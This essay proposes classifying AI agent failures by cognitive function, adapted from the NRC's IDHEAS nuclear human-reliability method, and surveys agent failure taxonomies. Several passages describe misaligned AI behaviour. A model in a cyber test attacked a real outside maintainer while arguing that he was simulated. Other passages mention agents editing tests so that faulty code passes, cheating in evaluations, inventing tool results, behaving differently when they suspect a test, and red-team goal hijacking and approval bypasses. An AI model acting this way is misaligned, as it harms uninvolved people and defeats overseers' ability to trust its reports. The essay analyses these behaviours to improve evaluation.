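# Organizing AI failure evidence by cognitive function instead of benchmark task

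## How human error data are pooled by function, and how AI failures are reported

An AI evaluation usually ends in a score on a named test, and that score is a poor guide to tasks outside the test. Evaluators can instead organize failure evidence by cognitive function, which is a kind of work that a task requires, such as perception or planning, described by what it achieves rather than by its mechanism. They record which function failed, how many chances it had to fail and what the conditions were. They can then combine evidence from many tests to estimate the risk on a new task. Analysts of human error in nuclear power already work this way, but whether the method suits language models and the agents built on them is far from settled.

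Suppose a company wants an AI agent to handle its supplier invoices, and an assessor has to estimate how often the agent will get the job wrong. Nobody has tested the agent on invoices, but the assessor has its scores on a few benchmarks, perhaps one of software bugs to fix and another of purchases to make on mock shopping sites. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. An agent is a language model running in a loop. It receives a description of the task, then repeatedly picks an action, such as opening a file or clicking a button, and receives the result, until it finishes or hits a limit. Software can log every step, and the log of a run's inputs, outputs and tool calls is called its trace.

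Suppose the agent completes 70% of the tasks on one benchmark. Suppose also that every failure comes from misreading a value on a page, that each task involves 20 readings, and that a single misreading fails the task. An invoice job with 100 readings is then equivalent to five benchmark tasks in a row. If misreadings are independent, the agent will finish the job with probability 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17%. If every failure instead comes from a bad plan made at the start, and the invoice job also needs one plan of about the same difficulty, the agent will finish it 70% of the time. The benchmark score is the same in both cases, so to choose between these forecasts, the assessor would need to know which function failed and how many opportunities it had. An opportunity is an occasion when the task called for a function and the function could have failed.

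The score also leaves out errors the agent corrected and the conditions under which it failed. A run in which the agent misread three figures and caught all three counts the same as a clean run. A failure on a two-page document with clear instructions counts the same as a failure on a 200-page document with contradictory ones. The traces contain much of this information, but somebody still has to read them and decide what went wrong and where.

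### Human reliability analysis and IDHEAS

Nuclear regulators face a similar shortage of evidence. A probabilistic risk assessment of a power plant identifies the ways an accident could unfold and estimates how likely each one is. Many of them depend on whether the operators act correctly, so the assessment includes a human reliability analysis. Analysts identify the actions that people could get wrong and estimate a human error probability for each, which is the number of times people fail at a task in a given context divided by the number of times they perform it.

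Counting errors is hard, even though the definition is simple. *Use of IDHEAS to Generalize Human Performance Data* (Xing and Chang, 2018) describes the ideal data set, in which the same people perform the same task thousands of times in an identical context, then repeat this in every other context. No power plant can run that experiment. An AI laboratory can come much closer because it can restart an agent from the same state as often as its budget allows. But AI evaluators mostly lack a record of which function failed and how many opportunities it had to fail.

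Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra count about fifty methods of human reliability analysis in *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*, a draft report from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Most start from a base probability for a type of failure and multiply it when conditions are bad, and many have never had much data to support their numbers. In 2006 the NRC's commissioners asked for either a single model or guidance on which model to use when. That request partly led to the Integrated Human Event Analysis System, or IDHEAS. *The General Methodology of An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS-G)* (Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra, 2021) sets out the general method. The NRC's *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022, is the working version, with step-by-step guidance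 and software for calculating probabilities.

IDHEAS divides human performance into five functions. The table gives a plain name for each, followed by the NRC's name. The last column gives the lowest error probability that the NRC staff allow for each function, which applies when no known adverse condition is present.

| Function | Name in IDHEAS | What it covers | Lowest error probability |
|---|---|---|---|
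| Perception | Detection | Noticing cues and gathering information from the surroundings | 1 in 10,000 |
| Situation understanding | Understanding | Fitting information into a mental model to make sense of what is happening | 1 in 1,000 |
| Planning | Decisionmaking | Choosing strategies, making and adapting plans, weighing options | 1 in 1,000 |
| Execution | Action execution | Carrying out a decision so as to change a component or system | 1 in 10,000 |
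| Coordination | Interteam coordination | How separate teams interact and work together | 1 in 1,000 |

A failure mode is a specific way in which a function fails. The general method describes failure modes at three levels. The top level is the failure of a whole function, and the middle level is the failure of one of its steps. Perception, for example, has five steps, from knowing what to look for to retaining or passing on what one has found. The bottom level consists of observable slips. The working version uses only the top level, so it has five failure modes.

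The conditions that make failure more or less likely are context factors, which IDHEAS calls performance-influencing factors. There are twenty, covering the surroundings, the equipment, the personnel and the task. Three of them get special treatment: how familiar the scenario is, how complete and reliable the information is, and how complex the task is. In the NRC's data any one of these can push the error rate from close to zero to a very high value without help from the others, so each contributes a base probability of its own. The remaining seventeen, which include noise, cold, fatigue and interruptions, enter as weights. A weight is the error rate with the factor present divided by the error rate without it. The probability of a failure mode is then

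P = P(base) × [1 + (w₁ − 1) + (w₂ − 1) + …]

with optional corrections for factors that interact and for errors that people catch in time. A separate term covers the chance that time runs out before anyone finishes the action.

Altmann and colleagues' experiment on interruptions, a worked example in the draft, shows how a weight is calculated. Participants carried out a memorized sequence of steps on a computer. They lost their place 2% of the time without interruption, 4% after a three-second interruption and 14% after a 22-second one, so the long interruption has a weight of 7. Participants also sometimes performed the correct step incorrectly, but the rate of these errors stayed at 2% throughout. Both kinds of error are failures of execution. If an analyst combined them, the long interruption would get a weight of 4 (16% against 4%, assuming the two kinds never coincide), which is wrong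 for either kind alone. The level of detail at which analysts record failures can therefore change the weight, even within one function.

### From a radio call to a row in a table

IDHEAS-DATA is the collection of evidence behind these numbers. Twenty of its 27 tables each cover one context factor, and the others hold data such as the lowest observed error rates, the joint effects of several factors, and the time people need to finish a task. The NRC staff filled the tables with data from control-room training simulators, maintenance records of German nuclear plants, air traffic control, ship-handling simulators, pharmacies, and laboratory experiments on students and drivers. In the first step, which they call generalization, the staff work out which function failed in a published study and which context factors were present, then enter the error rates under those headings.

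Pooling by function groups data from different jobs. The category for perception with many competing signals includes data from reactor operators in training, whose alarm detection was unsatisfactory 2 times in 953 when the alarm board was dark and 6 times in 155 when it was overloaded. It also includes data from research on how people respond to warning signals, with error rates of at most 5% for up to ten signals and 25% for more than forty.

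Prinzo and colleagues' study of aircraft pilots shows what it takes to produce such a row. Air traffic controllers radio instructions to pilots, who hold them in memory and read them back at the end of the transmission. In thousands of transmissions, the researchers measured how often pilots read back key messages incorrectly or left them out as the transmissions grew more complex.

Xing and colleagues first described the task, in which a pilot works alone, with no colleague checking and no time limit. They then took the error rates for different numbers of key messages in a transmission: 3.6% for five, 5% for eight, 11% for eleven, 23% for fifteen, 32% for seventeen, and more than half for over twenty.

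The analysts then had to choose a cognitive function for the errors. They had described the task's cognitive activities as perceiving and communicating information. That sounds like perception, and IDHEAS includes retaining and communicating perceived information as a step of perception. But they classified the errors under situation understanding, reasoning that a pilot has to identify, comprehend and relate all the messages in a transmission. That choice is defensible, but another analyst could reasonably have chosen perception and used the same error rates to inform a different probability.

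The staff recorded the context last. The main factor was task complexity, specifically the number of messages a person must keep in mind. The staff also noted that nobody checked the pilots' work, that the recordings mixed normal and emergency operation, and that flying experience did not correlate with error rates. All of this fits into one row of the table for task complexity. In a second row from the same study, the error rate rises from 3.8% for transmissions with one topic to 26% for those with four.

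The draft also contains a second, conflicting account of the pilot study. An earlier passage gives an error rate of 30% at a complexity of 12, but the table gives 11% at eleven messages and 23% at fifteen. Xing and colleagues warn that nobody had independently verified the entries, and they advise practitioners against using them unchecked. The NRC released a final version, *The Integrated Human Event Analysis System*, in January 2025 and *A Human Error Handbook and Verification of IDHEAS-DATA* that July.

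Some studies cannot provide an error rate. Gertman and colleagues reviewed 37 events at nuclear plants and found 270 human errors, with several in every event. This count shows which kinds of error are most common in accidents, but it cannot give a probability because nobody knows how many times the same staff did the same things correctly. A list of AI agent failures has the same limitation unless somebody also counts the opportunities for failure.

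### From rows to probabilities

Once the tables were filled, the NRC staff had to combine rows that differed in almost every way to get a usable probability. They call this step integration. Their worked example is the lowest error probability for perception.

The staff had twelve rows of data, with error rates from 1 in 10,000 to 9 in 1,000. Few came from ideal conditions, so the staff adjusted the rates. They divided a rate by 5 if nobody had checked the work and by 5 to 10 if the task was complex, and multiplied it by 2 to 10 if people could catch and undo their errors. The adjusted rates averaged 3.6 in 10,000 for nuclear operations, 2.8 for other operations and 1.7 for the group labelled as controlled experiments. The staff took this as a sign that the different kinds of evidence converge, and chose 1 in 10,000, near the bottom of the spread.

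The agreement deserves some suspicion. The adjustment factors came from the staff's own initial estimates, and a divisor that can be anything from 5 to 10 leaves a good deal of room. A ninety-fold spread in the raw rates shrank to a roughly two-fold difference between averages largely because of the adjustments. (One of the twelve also contains a slip: 0.005 divided by 10 appears as 0.0002. It hardly matters, since the staff took their answer from the low end anyway.)

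Other rules were even cruder. When a study's errors mixed two functions, the staff split the error rate evenly between them by default. When there was evidence that a context factor harmed performance but no error rates were available, they gave the factor a provisional weight of 1.1 or 1.2. They integrated the data by hand in 2019. They had considered fitting all the parameters at once by regression, but decided against it because, with so few data and so many unknowns, the results would have been unstable.

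It would be easy to conclude that the whole exercise is expert judgment with extra steps. I think that undersells it.

The older methods gave analysts a probability with little supporting information. With IDHEAS-DATA, an analyst who doubts a probability can find the data rows it is based on, see how the staff processed them, and revise the probability when a better study becomes available.

### What the analogy assumes

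Applying this method to AI agents assumes that the same functions recur across tasks, that an analyst can assign each failure to one of those functions, and that failure rates carry over from task to task once the analyst adjusts for context.

There is good reason to think that the same cognitive functions recur across human tasks. Xing and colleagues hold that any human task uses some or all of the five functions, and the NRC staff based the scheme on a literature analysis that Chang, Xing and DeJesus Segarra call extensive in *IDHEAS Suite for Human Reliability Analysis*. Pilots' read-back errors rise steeply beyond about eleven items, and people's responses to warning signals deteriorate in a similar way. Xing and colleagues connect both patterns to the limits of working memory. Pilots and reactor operators have much the same working memory, so there is reason to expect evidence about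 one group to be relevant to the other.

There is no such guarantee for AI agents. An agent that reads a web page as text and one that reads a screenshot of it both use perception, but their underlying mechanisms may have little in common. Even a single model might be good at reading tables and bad at reading charts. Perception could therefore be part of every task an agent performs, almost by definition, without helping to predict how often the agent will fail at the next one.

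Assigning failures to functions is hard even with human data, as the pilots' errors and the German maintenance records show. When a technician in the German records misread a meter during a procedure, the NRC staff could not tell whether perception or execution had failed, because reading the meter was part of carrying out the procedure. Assigning AI agents' failures is easier in some ways, because a trace contains far more detail than a recording of a pilot's voice and analysts can rerun the agent from any saved step. But a long run has many places where the trouble could have started, and an error may become visible well after the step that caused it.

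The assumption that rates carry over is the most demanding, because the analyst has to know how context factors combine. The NRC's formula adds their effects. Most of the reviews that Xing and colleagues collected support this, including Liu and Liu's analysis of 31 papers, which found that multiplying the effects tends to overestimate error rates. But the draft also contains a case that neither rule predicts. Pilots under acceleration misread 7% of brightly lit instrument dials at both 2 g and 4 g. With a thousandth of the light, they misread 20% at 2 g. Since the extra acceleration made no difference in good light, adding and multiplying both predict 20% at 4 g in dim light, but the pilots misread 45%. An assessor who had measured the two factors separately would have badly underestimated their combined effect. An AI agent given both a long document and unclear instructions could likewise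 fail more often than the separate effects predict.

The NRC staff are cautious about applying error rates outside the setting where they were measured. They rank evidence from nuclear operations above evidence from other industries, and both above laboratory experiments. They use the outside data mainly to fill gaps, because data from another field are better than no data. They can also use records of human error from as far back as the 1950s, because the people in them had the same kind of memory and attention as the people who run reactors today. But developers replace language models within months, and a rate measured on one model may not hold for its successor, so an analyst of AI failures has to treat the model itself as part of the context.

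## Choosing the functions and setting their boundaries

The NRC staff defined their five functions for people. In their account, perception depends on the senses, attention and alertness. An analyst cannot find these in an AI agent's trace, which contains text, images and tool calls in order. To apply the functions to agents, evaluators have to define each one by an input and an output that they can locate in the trace, and they need a standard for calling the output wrong.

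### Five functions for an agent

| Function | Input | Output | It fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | Raw material from outside the model, such as a file, a screenshot or a tool's reply | A record of what the material contains | The record omits, alters or adds something that matters to the task |
| Situation understanding | Several such records, plus what the model already knows | An account of the situation, such as a diagnosis or a prediction | The account does not follow from the records, or it rests on false background knowledge |
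| Planning | An account of the situation, plus the goal and its limits | A decision or a series of steps | The steps would miss the goal or break a limit even if the account were true |
| Execution | A decision | A command, edit, click or message | The action differs from the decision |
| Coordination | Work and messages from separate agents or people | Work that fits together | Each party does its own part properly and the parts do not fit |

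Every standard in the last column measures how well a function handles its input, even if that input is wrong. A plan based on a false reading can therefore still be a good plan, and an agent that faithfully carries out a foolish decision has succeeded at execution.

Suppose a coding agent is working on a payroll program that pays some staff twice, and a web agent has been told to buy the cheapest refundable ticket for a train that arrives before noon today. Perception fails if the coding agent misreads the faulty line number in an error log as 241 instead of 214, or if the web agent reads a fare of €48 as €43. Situation understanding fails if the coding agent reads the logs correctly but blames the tax module, when the logs together show that the program resends a payment whenever the bank is slow to reply. The web agent makes the same kind of mistake if it correctly reads that a train departs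 at 23:40 and arrives at 07:15, but doesn't realize that the train arrives tomorrow.

The line between perception and understanding is hard to draw, because the NRC's version of perception already includes recognizing what a signal means. In one NRC example, no single instrument shows that a steam generator tube has ruptured, so the operator has to infer it from radiation readings, water levels and flow rates. Evaluators can classify an error as a failure of perception if a source stated the fact outright, and as a failure of understanding if the agent had to infer it. This test puts the pilots' read-back errors under perception, because the controller had stated every message, although the NRC staff put them under understanding. The test is cruder than the staff's reasoning, but it should be easier for different analysts to apply in the same way.

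Suppose both agents understand their situations. The coding agent decides to leave the fault alone and delete duplicate payments at the end of each month, and the web agent decides on the cheapest ticket even though it is not refundable. These are planning failures. If the coding agent makes the right decision but edits a function with a similar name in another file, or the web agent decides on the 9:15 train but clicks the 9:45, that is an execution failure. To tell the two apart, the analyst needs a record of what the agent decided. If the agent didn't write one, the analyst may have to leave the label undecided.

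Detailed instructions do not remove the need for planning. Control-room operators work from written procedures, but the NRC staff point out that these do not fit every situation, so operators sometimes have to interpret, revise or supplement them. An agent with a long list of developer instructions is in much the same position.

Coordination needs the tightest boundary, since almost any failure in a group looks like a failure of teamwork. The NRC's earlier review of cognitive research listed teamwork as the fifth function. In the general method, the staff narrowed it to interaction between teams, because the other four functions already covered interaction within a team and the staff did not want to count it twice. For AI agents, the closest equivalent of a team is a context window, the text a model has available when it chooses its next step. Two agents with separate context windows count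 as separate teams, even if they run on the same model. If one of them misreads a file and passes the wrong figure on, that is a failure of perception, even though the error spread through a message. Coordination fails when one coding agent renames a function while another, working in parallel, adds new calls to the old name. It also fails when a search agent and a payment agent each leave the refund option for the other to select.

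### Other lists of AI abilities

Researchers have drawn up longer lists of cognitive abilities for AI, mainly to measure progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with the breadth of human ability. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) presents Google DeepMind's framework, which relates AI systems' capabilities to human cognitive abilities. The company's announcement, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026), lists ten abilities, including perception, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, generation (producing text, speech and actions) and metacognition (a system's knowledge and monitoring of its own thinking).

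*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It scores a system on ten equally weighted components from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory of human intelligence, including long-term memory storage and processing speed.

The idea of evaluating AI by ability is older than today's language models. *AI Evaluation* (2014) observes that the broad abilities in CHC theory roughly match the subfields of AI, such as reasoning, learning and perception. It also distinguishes tasks, which are measuring instruments, from abilities, which are constructs that a researcher infers from performance on tasks. An evaluator who moves from tasks to abilities gains generality but no longer has a clear definition of what to test.

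These lists were designed to describe systems, and they work less well as labels for failures. A researcher who wants to measure memory can design a test that depends on little else, but an analyst of agent failures can't choose the task. Suppose a coding agent overlooks a warning 200 lines up in a log. On Google's list this could be a failure of perception, attention or memory, and the trace may not show which. The NRC staff had the same difficulty with what they call cognitive mechanisms, such as attention, vigilance and working memory. Because these overlap so much, the staff decided that it isn't meaningful to classify a task failure by the mechanism that failed. They kept the mechanisms to explain why a function fails. Evaluators can likewise record attention and memory beside the label as possible explanations.

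The lists based on human intelligence tests also miss much of what agents do. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that definitions of this kind leave out autonomous agency. A person taking an intelligence test rarely has to change anything in the world or fit their work to someone else's, so these tests barely measure execution or coordination. Google's list covers more of what agents do because it includes actions under generation.

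The five functions have no category for learning. If an agent repeats a mistake after a user has corrected it, both mistakes get the same label, and the totals don't show the failure to learn unless the analyst notes it separately.

### How finely to divide

CHC theory describes abilities at several levels of detail. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow abilities at the base. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) lists 16 broad abilities and more than 80 narrow ones in one version of the theory. The NRC's general method likewise divides its five functions into 28 steps, from five for perception to seven for coordination.

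Broad categories each contain more failures, so their failure rates can be estimated more precisely. If an evaluator sorts 60 failures and they spread evenly, each of five functions gets 12, but each of 28 steps gets only about two. If failures occur independently, the random error in a count is roughly its square root, so the estimated failure rate would be uncertain by about 30% for a function and about 70% for a step. Real failures are unlikely to spread evenly, and many steps would have none.

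Narrow categories mix fewer causes. Suppose a model misreads 1% of tables and 20% of charts, and a benchmark has nine tables for every chart. The model will misread 2.9% of the benchmark. If its next job consists entirely of charts, that figure is too low by a factor of about seven, and more data from the same benchmark won't correct it.

Evaluators can get some of both advantages if they record failures in detail and combine them later. An analyst who has written "misread a value in a chart" can later count it under perception, but one who has written only "perception" has to reread the trace to find out what the model misread. Evaluators lose little by merging narrow kinds of failure that rise and fall together, but two kinds need separate rates if they respond differently to the same condition, as losing one's place and performing a step wrongly did in the interruption experiment.

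### Rules for hard cases

Analysts need written rules before they start reading traces, because they could otherwise easily adjust a boundary to fit the failure they are reading. The rules below follow from the definitions in the table.

1. Judge each step by the input it had. If an agent misreads "out of stock" in a screenshot as "in stock" and plans a purchase, perception has failed once. Planning has had an opportunity and has not failed, because the plan suited the page as the agent read it. If the plan would have exceeded the budget even with the item in stock, planning has failed too.

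2. For a forgotten instruction, find the point where it dropped out. If the instruction was still in the context window and the agent planned without it, planning has failed. If the plan included it and the action did not, execution has failed. If the agent left it out of a summary of its own work, situation understanding failed when the agent wrote the summary. If the surrounding software cut the text off, no function has failed, and the missing instruction is a context factor.

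3. Treat an invented tool result as a failure of perception. An agent that reports a successful test it never ran has recorded something that no source contains. The same applies when a tool returns an error and the agent supplies a plausible number. If the agent had decided to run the test and then skipped it, execution has failed as well. If its reasoning shows that it knew it had no result, the analyst should consider a failure of motive.

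4. Put false background knowledge under situation understanding. A coding agent may call a library function that does not exist. The call matches the decision, so execution has worked, but the agent has a wrong picture of the library. The NRC staff also treat a person's knowledge as part of understanding, because people use it to interpret what they perceive.

5. Count exhausted limits separately. A run that ends because the agent has used up its steps or filled its context window may contain no error at all. The NRC's separate term for running out of time is a good precedent.

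Rule 2 is the most open to dispute. An instruction can be in the context window and still have little influence on the model, which some researchers would rather call a failure of attention or memory. The rule classifies this as a planning failure because the trace shows that the model received the instruction and produced a plan that ignored it. The classification doesn't imply anything about how the model processed the instruction.

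### Memory and self-checking

Both AGI lists include memory as a separate item, and Google's also includes metacognition, which covers self-checking. The NRC staff put memory and checking inside the other functions. In their scheme, perception includes verifying and retaining what one has perceived, so a person who reads a gauge and forgets the figure before using it has failed at perception. Understanding includes verifying and revising one's account of the situation, and planning includes evaluating the plan.

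The main advantage of having no separate function for self-checking is that it avoids double counting. Every error that reaches the end of a run is also one the agent did not catch, so a separate function would count an uncaught misreading under both perception and checking, and the second count would add no information. It is better to give the misreading one label and record whether the agent caught it. An agent that misreads three figures and corrects all three then has three perception failures and three recoveries, which an evaluator can use to estimate how much checking helps. When checking is the agent's job, however, missing an error is itself a failure that needs a label. An agent that misses a bug while reviewing other people's code has failed at perception if it misread the code, or at understanding if it misjudged what the code does.

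The case for a separate memory category is stronger for agents than for people, because much of an agent's memory is text, while a person's forgetting leaves no trace. When the context window fills up, the software around many agents has the model summarize its work so far and continue from the summary, a step known as compaction. An analyst can compare the summary with the text it replaced and count both the omissions and the opportunities for them, and so could calculate a failure rate for memory.

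Even so, a summary is an account of the situation. To write a good one, the model has to decide what matters, and it can distort a fact as easily as omit it. Rule 2 therefore puts faulty summaries under situation understanding, and analysts should add a tag showing that the failure happened at compaction. If the tagged failures follow their own pattern, evaluators can separate them later without rereading anything.

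### When the model can do the task but does something else

Suppose the coding agent knows how to fix the payroll program but instead changes the test so that the faulty program passes. Its perception is accurate, it understands the fault, and it makes the edit it intended. This is a failure of motive because the model can do the task properly but does something else.

IDHEAS has no obvious place for such a case, because none of the NRC's five failure modes or twenty context factors concerns a person's willingness to follow the rules. That is understandable in a method for licensed operators, since an analyst can usually assume they are trying to keep the plant safe, but the assumption is weaker for AI agents.

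*Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, describes a serious example. In July 2026, AISI was testing the hacking skills of Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. The model had internet access and was asked to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. It went outside the exercise and tried to attack a real software maintainer who had no connection to the test. The attempt caused no real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs.

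An analyst with only the trace might well label this a failure of situation understanding, because Mythos 5 described the maintainer as a simulated character in the exercise. It could even be a memory failure, because the summary the model wrote at compaction used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people, so its later steps started from a false premise.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested these explanations by replaying the episode with simulated tools and no internet connection. They first replaced the misleading words in the summary with neutral ones, then added up to sixteen pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise or that the internet was real. With each version, they either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the maintainer and the limits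 of the exercise.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and would harm a real person. With sixteen additions, it still went on with the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it went on with the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

These results are evidence against a simple failure to understand. The added facts changed the model's answers, so it could evidently combine them correctly, but they did not change its actions. A direct prohibition stopped most of the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues also catalogued fifteen kinds of invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In a typical one, the model noticed a settings file for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human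 programmers use such assistants. A model that was merely confused would sometimes err in the other direction. Mythos 5 also gave more of these arguments than less capable Anthropic models did. The researchers call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured models whose conclusions let them finish the task, though they describe their evidence for this cause as indirect.

Planning is a more serious rival explanation, because a model that answers a question correctly may never consider it during a long task. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of attacking runs included explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. The gap between answer and behaviour also depended on how the question was worded. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked despite answering that this would harm real people, but only three showed a clear gap when the question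 was whether the maintainer was real.

Planning could be stretched to cover all this. The NRC includes managing goals and decision criteria in planning, and it lists cognitive biases among the mechanisms behind bad decisions. A limit on whom the agent may target is a decision criterion, and the agent's plan violated it. This reading spares the analyst from guessing at motives, and it fits a scheme that defines functions by what they achieve.

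Evaluators would expect planning failures to become rarer as models become more capable and more common as tasks become harder. Failures of motive need not follow either pattern, so counting them as planning failures would make the planning failure rate misleading. In a separate analysis of cyber evaluations, UK AISI found that every model it tested tried to cheat some of the time, with no clear relation to capability, and concluded that training details substantially shape this behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios resembling the incident. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver an attack on an outsider in 60% of runs, and the later Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%. An evaluator who counted these attempts as planning failures would greatly underestimate Mythos 5's ability to plan ordinary tasks, such as a train journey. A separate category for motive keeps the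 planning failure rate usable, which seems to justify adding one.

The analyst needs more evidence for this label than for the others. A correct answer on a second attempt is not enough, because a model that misreads one chart in ten will also usually read it correctly when asked again. The departures should also tend to favor a particular outcome, such as finishing the task or getting a higher score, as Mythos 5's arguments did. If the analyst cannot rerun or question the model, the right label is often "undetermined".

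Failures of motive also need their own denominator, the number of times a forbidden route was open to the agent and would have helped it. GPT-5.5 never tried to deliver an attack in the 100 scenarios, but this is weak evidence of restraint because the main reason it gave in its reasoning was practical obstacles. Opus 4.8's rate of 8% may be too low because the model filled its context window before reaching the turn limit in 153 of 200 runs.

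Even an accurately measured failure rate may not carry over from tests to ordinary use. Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment (whether it acts as intended), while the newer Anthropic models did so far more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore could not tell how much of the newer models' improvement came from better behaviour and how much from recognizing the test. Suspecting a test may well lead a model to stop breaking rules, but it is unlikely to make the model misread fewer charts. In a review of separate incidents, Anthropic reported that biased reasoning had declined across its production models over time, but it found no single root cause.

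## What existing agent failure taxonomies record

Researchers have already labelled failures in thousands of agent traces. Translating those labels into the five functions would save an evaluator a great deal of reading, but whether this works depends on what the labels describe. "Step repetition", for example, describes a visible error, but the agent may have repeated the step because it misread the first result, lost track of it or had no better plan.

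### How researchers built the main taxonomies

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and Pan, 2025) introduced MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which is probably the most widely used taxonomy. A multi-agent system divides a task among several agents, often with roles such as programmer and reviewer. The researchers identified 14 failure modes in three groups using grounded theory, a social science method in which analysts read the material first and then develop categories from it.

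*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports the share of failures in each category from an early version of MAST, which drew on more than 200 traces from seven systems. Specification issues, such as disobeying the task description, made up 41.8% of failures, misalignment between agents 36.9%, and problems with verifying the result 21.3%. Cemri and Pan have since expanded the data to 1,642 traces, using a language model to apply the labels, and the shares have changed.

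In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) labelled individual errors within each run. They collected 148 traces from two agent systems. One ran on OpenAI's o3-mini and answered questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web searches and other tools. The other ran on Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and fixed bugs from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problems in open-source software. Four annotators with software engineering experience found 841 errors of twenty types, which the researchers grouped under reasoning, system execution, and planning and coordination.

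Formatting errors and failures to comply with instructions account for 353 of the 841 errors, or 42%. Deshpande and colleagues take this as a sign that models struggle with high-level reasoning, but their set-up also contributed. To produce more errors, they added rules for the coding agent, such as limits on output length, which gave it more instructions to break. About 44% of the 353 errors had little impact on the run.

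The two parts of TRAIL also have quite different error rates. The counts in *What Is Your Agent's GPA?* (2025) add up to 570 errors in the 117 GAIA traces, which leaves 271 for the 31 coding traces, or about five errors per GAIA trace and nine per coding trace. But *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) points out that the coding traces are much longer and contain more tool calls, so the coding agent had more chances to go wrong.

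*AgentDebug*, which first appeared in 2025, sorts failures by the part of the agent that failed. Its five headings are memory, reflection, planning, action and system-level operations. The researchers annotated failed runs from GAIA, ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) and WebShop (a mock online shop). They then built a larger data set by merging diagnoses proposed by several language models.

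Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, used failure mode and effects analysis for its *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper* (April 2025). The team listed the ways current and future systems could fail and what would follow, drawing on interviews and threat modelling instead of a count of failed runs.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven categories based on a year of red-team attacks on deployed agents. One is goal hijacking, in which an attacker's instructions look like part of the task but redirect the agent's goal. The update describes frequencies only in words, such as "very high frequency" for successful bypasses of human approval. Exact counts would add little, because they would partly reflect which attacks the red teamers chose to try.

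### Successors from 2026

*AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what a functional analysis needs. It covers 170 failed runs: 39 from τ-bench, where an agent handles requests from a shop's customers; 42 from Flash, a system that diagnoses faults in cloud services; 44 from Magentic-One, a general-purpose multi-agent system; and 45 from two earlier collections, MAST and Who&When. Three annotators developed nine categories on the runs from the first three sources, froze the definitions, and then applied them to the last 45 to see whether they still fitted.

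Each run has one main label, for the earliest failure from which the agent did not recover. Converted from percentages into runs, the labels are distributed as follows. (The percentages for the last set add up to only 97.7%, so one run is missing.)

| Category in AgentRx | Runs |
|---|---|
| Misinterpretation of tool output | 52 |
| Failure to follow instructions or the plan | 41 |
| Under-specified user intent | 21 |
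| Invention of new information | 17 |
| Intent–plan misalignment | 13 |
| Guardrails triggered | 10 |
| System failure | 8 |
| Intent not supported | 6 |
| Invalid invocation (a malformed tool call) | 1 |

The mix of failures differs greatly between systems, which the totals don't show. Under-specified requests caused a third of the failures on τ-bench and none in Magentic-One. Guardrails, meaning safety policies or access restrictions that blocked the agent, caused none of the failures on τ-bench and a fifth in Magentic-One. An evaluator who used a shop assistant's failures to predict a web researcher's would therefore badly mispredict the mix.

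*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers many more runs (3,211) and uses 26 narrow labels grouped under 17 broad ones. Samples of 50 traces contained every broad label but only about 21 of the narrow ones, and even samples of 2,000 sometimes missed one. Misread tool output is among the rarest labels in this dataset but the most common in AgentRx. The two teams studied different systems, and one was looking for communication problems, so the figures could both be right, but neither is a general estimate of how often agents misread tool output.

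*TRACE* (Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues) analysed about 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks. Its taxonomy is the closest of these to sorting by function, because it links each type of failure to a skill, such as tracking the state of a task, following a policy or correcting one's own mistakes. Some failure patterns recurred across benchmarks and model families, which is encouraging for pooling data, but they could still occur at very different rates.

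Two of the three main categories in *TRACE*, monitoring and outcome evaluation, concern self-checking. In the five-function scheme, self-checking is a property of the other functions, so an evaluator would have to find out what each unnoticed error was before counting it under one of them.

Some researchers doubt that a fixed list is the right tool. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* describes software that generates 15 to 30 failure codes from the traces of a particular system. Language models that used these codes to choose between an agent's attempts set a new high score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Tailored codes may well be better for repairing a given agent, but two agents can end up with no codes in common, so an evaluator who wants to compare them has to return to the traces.

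### What the categories describe

Many of these categories describe a visible symptom, such as step repetition or premature termination in MAST, and few describe a cognitive function. A symptom is a convenient label because it is easy to recognize in a trace, but it can have many causes.

Other failure categories refer to parts of an agent's architecture, such as "memory" and "reflection" in *AgentDebug*. These suit engineers who want to know which part to repair. But an agent without a separate memory module can still lose track of a fact, and two agents may use their memory modules for quite different work.

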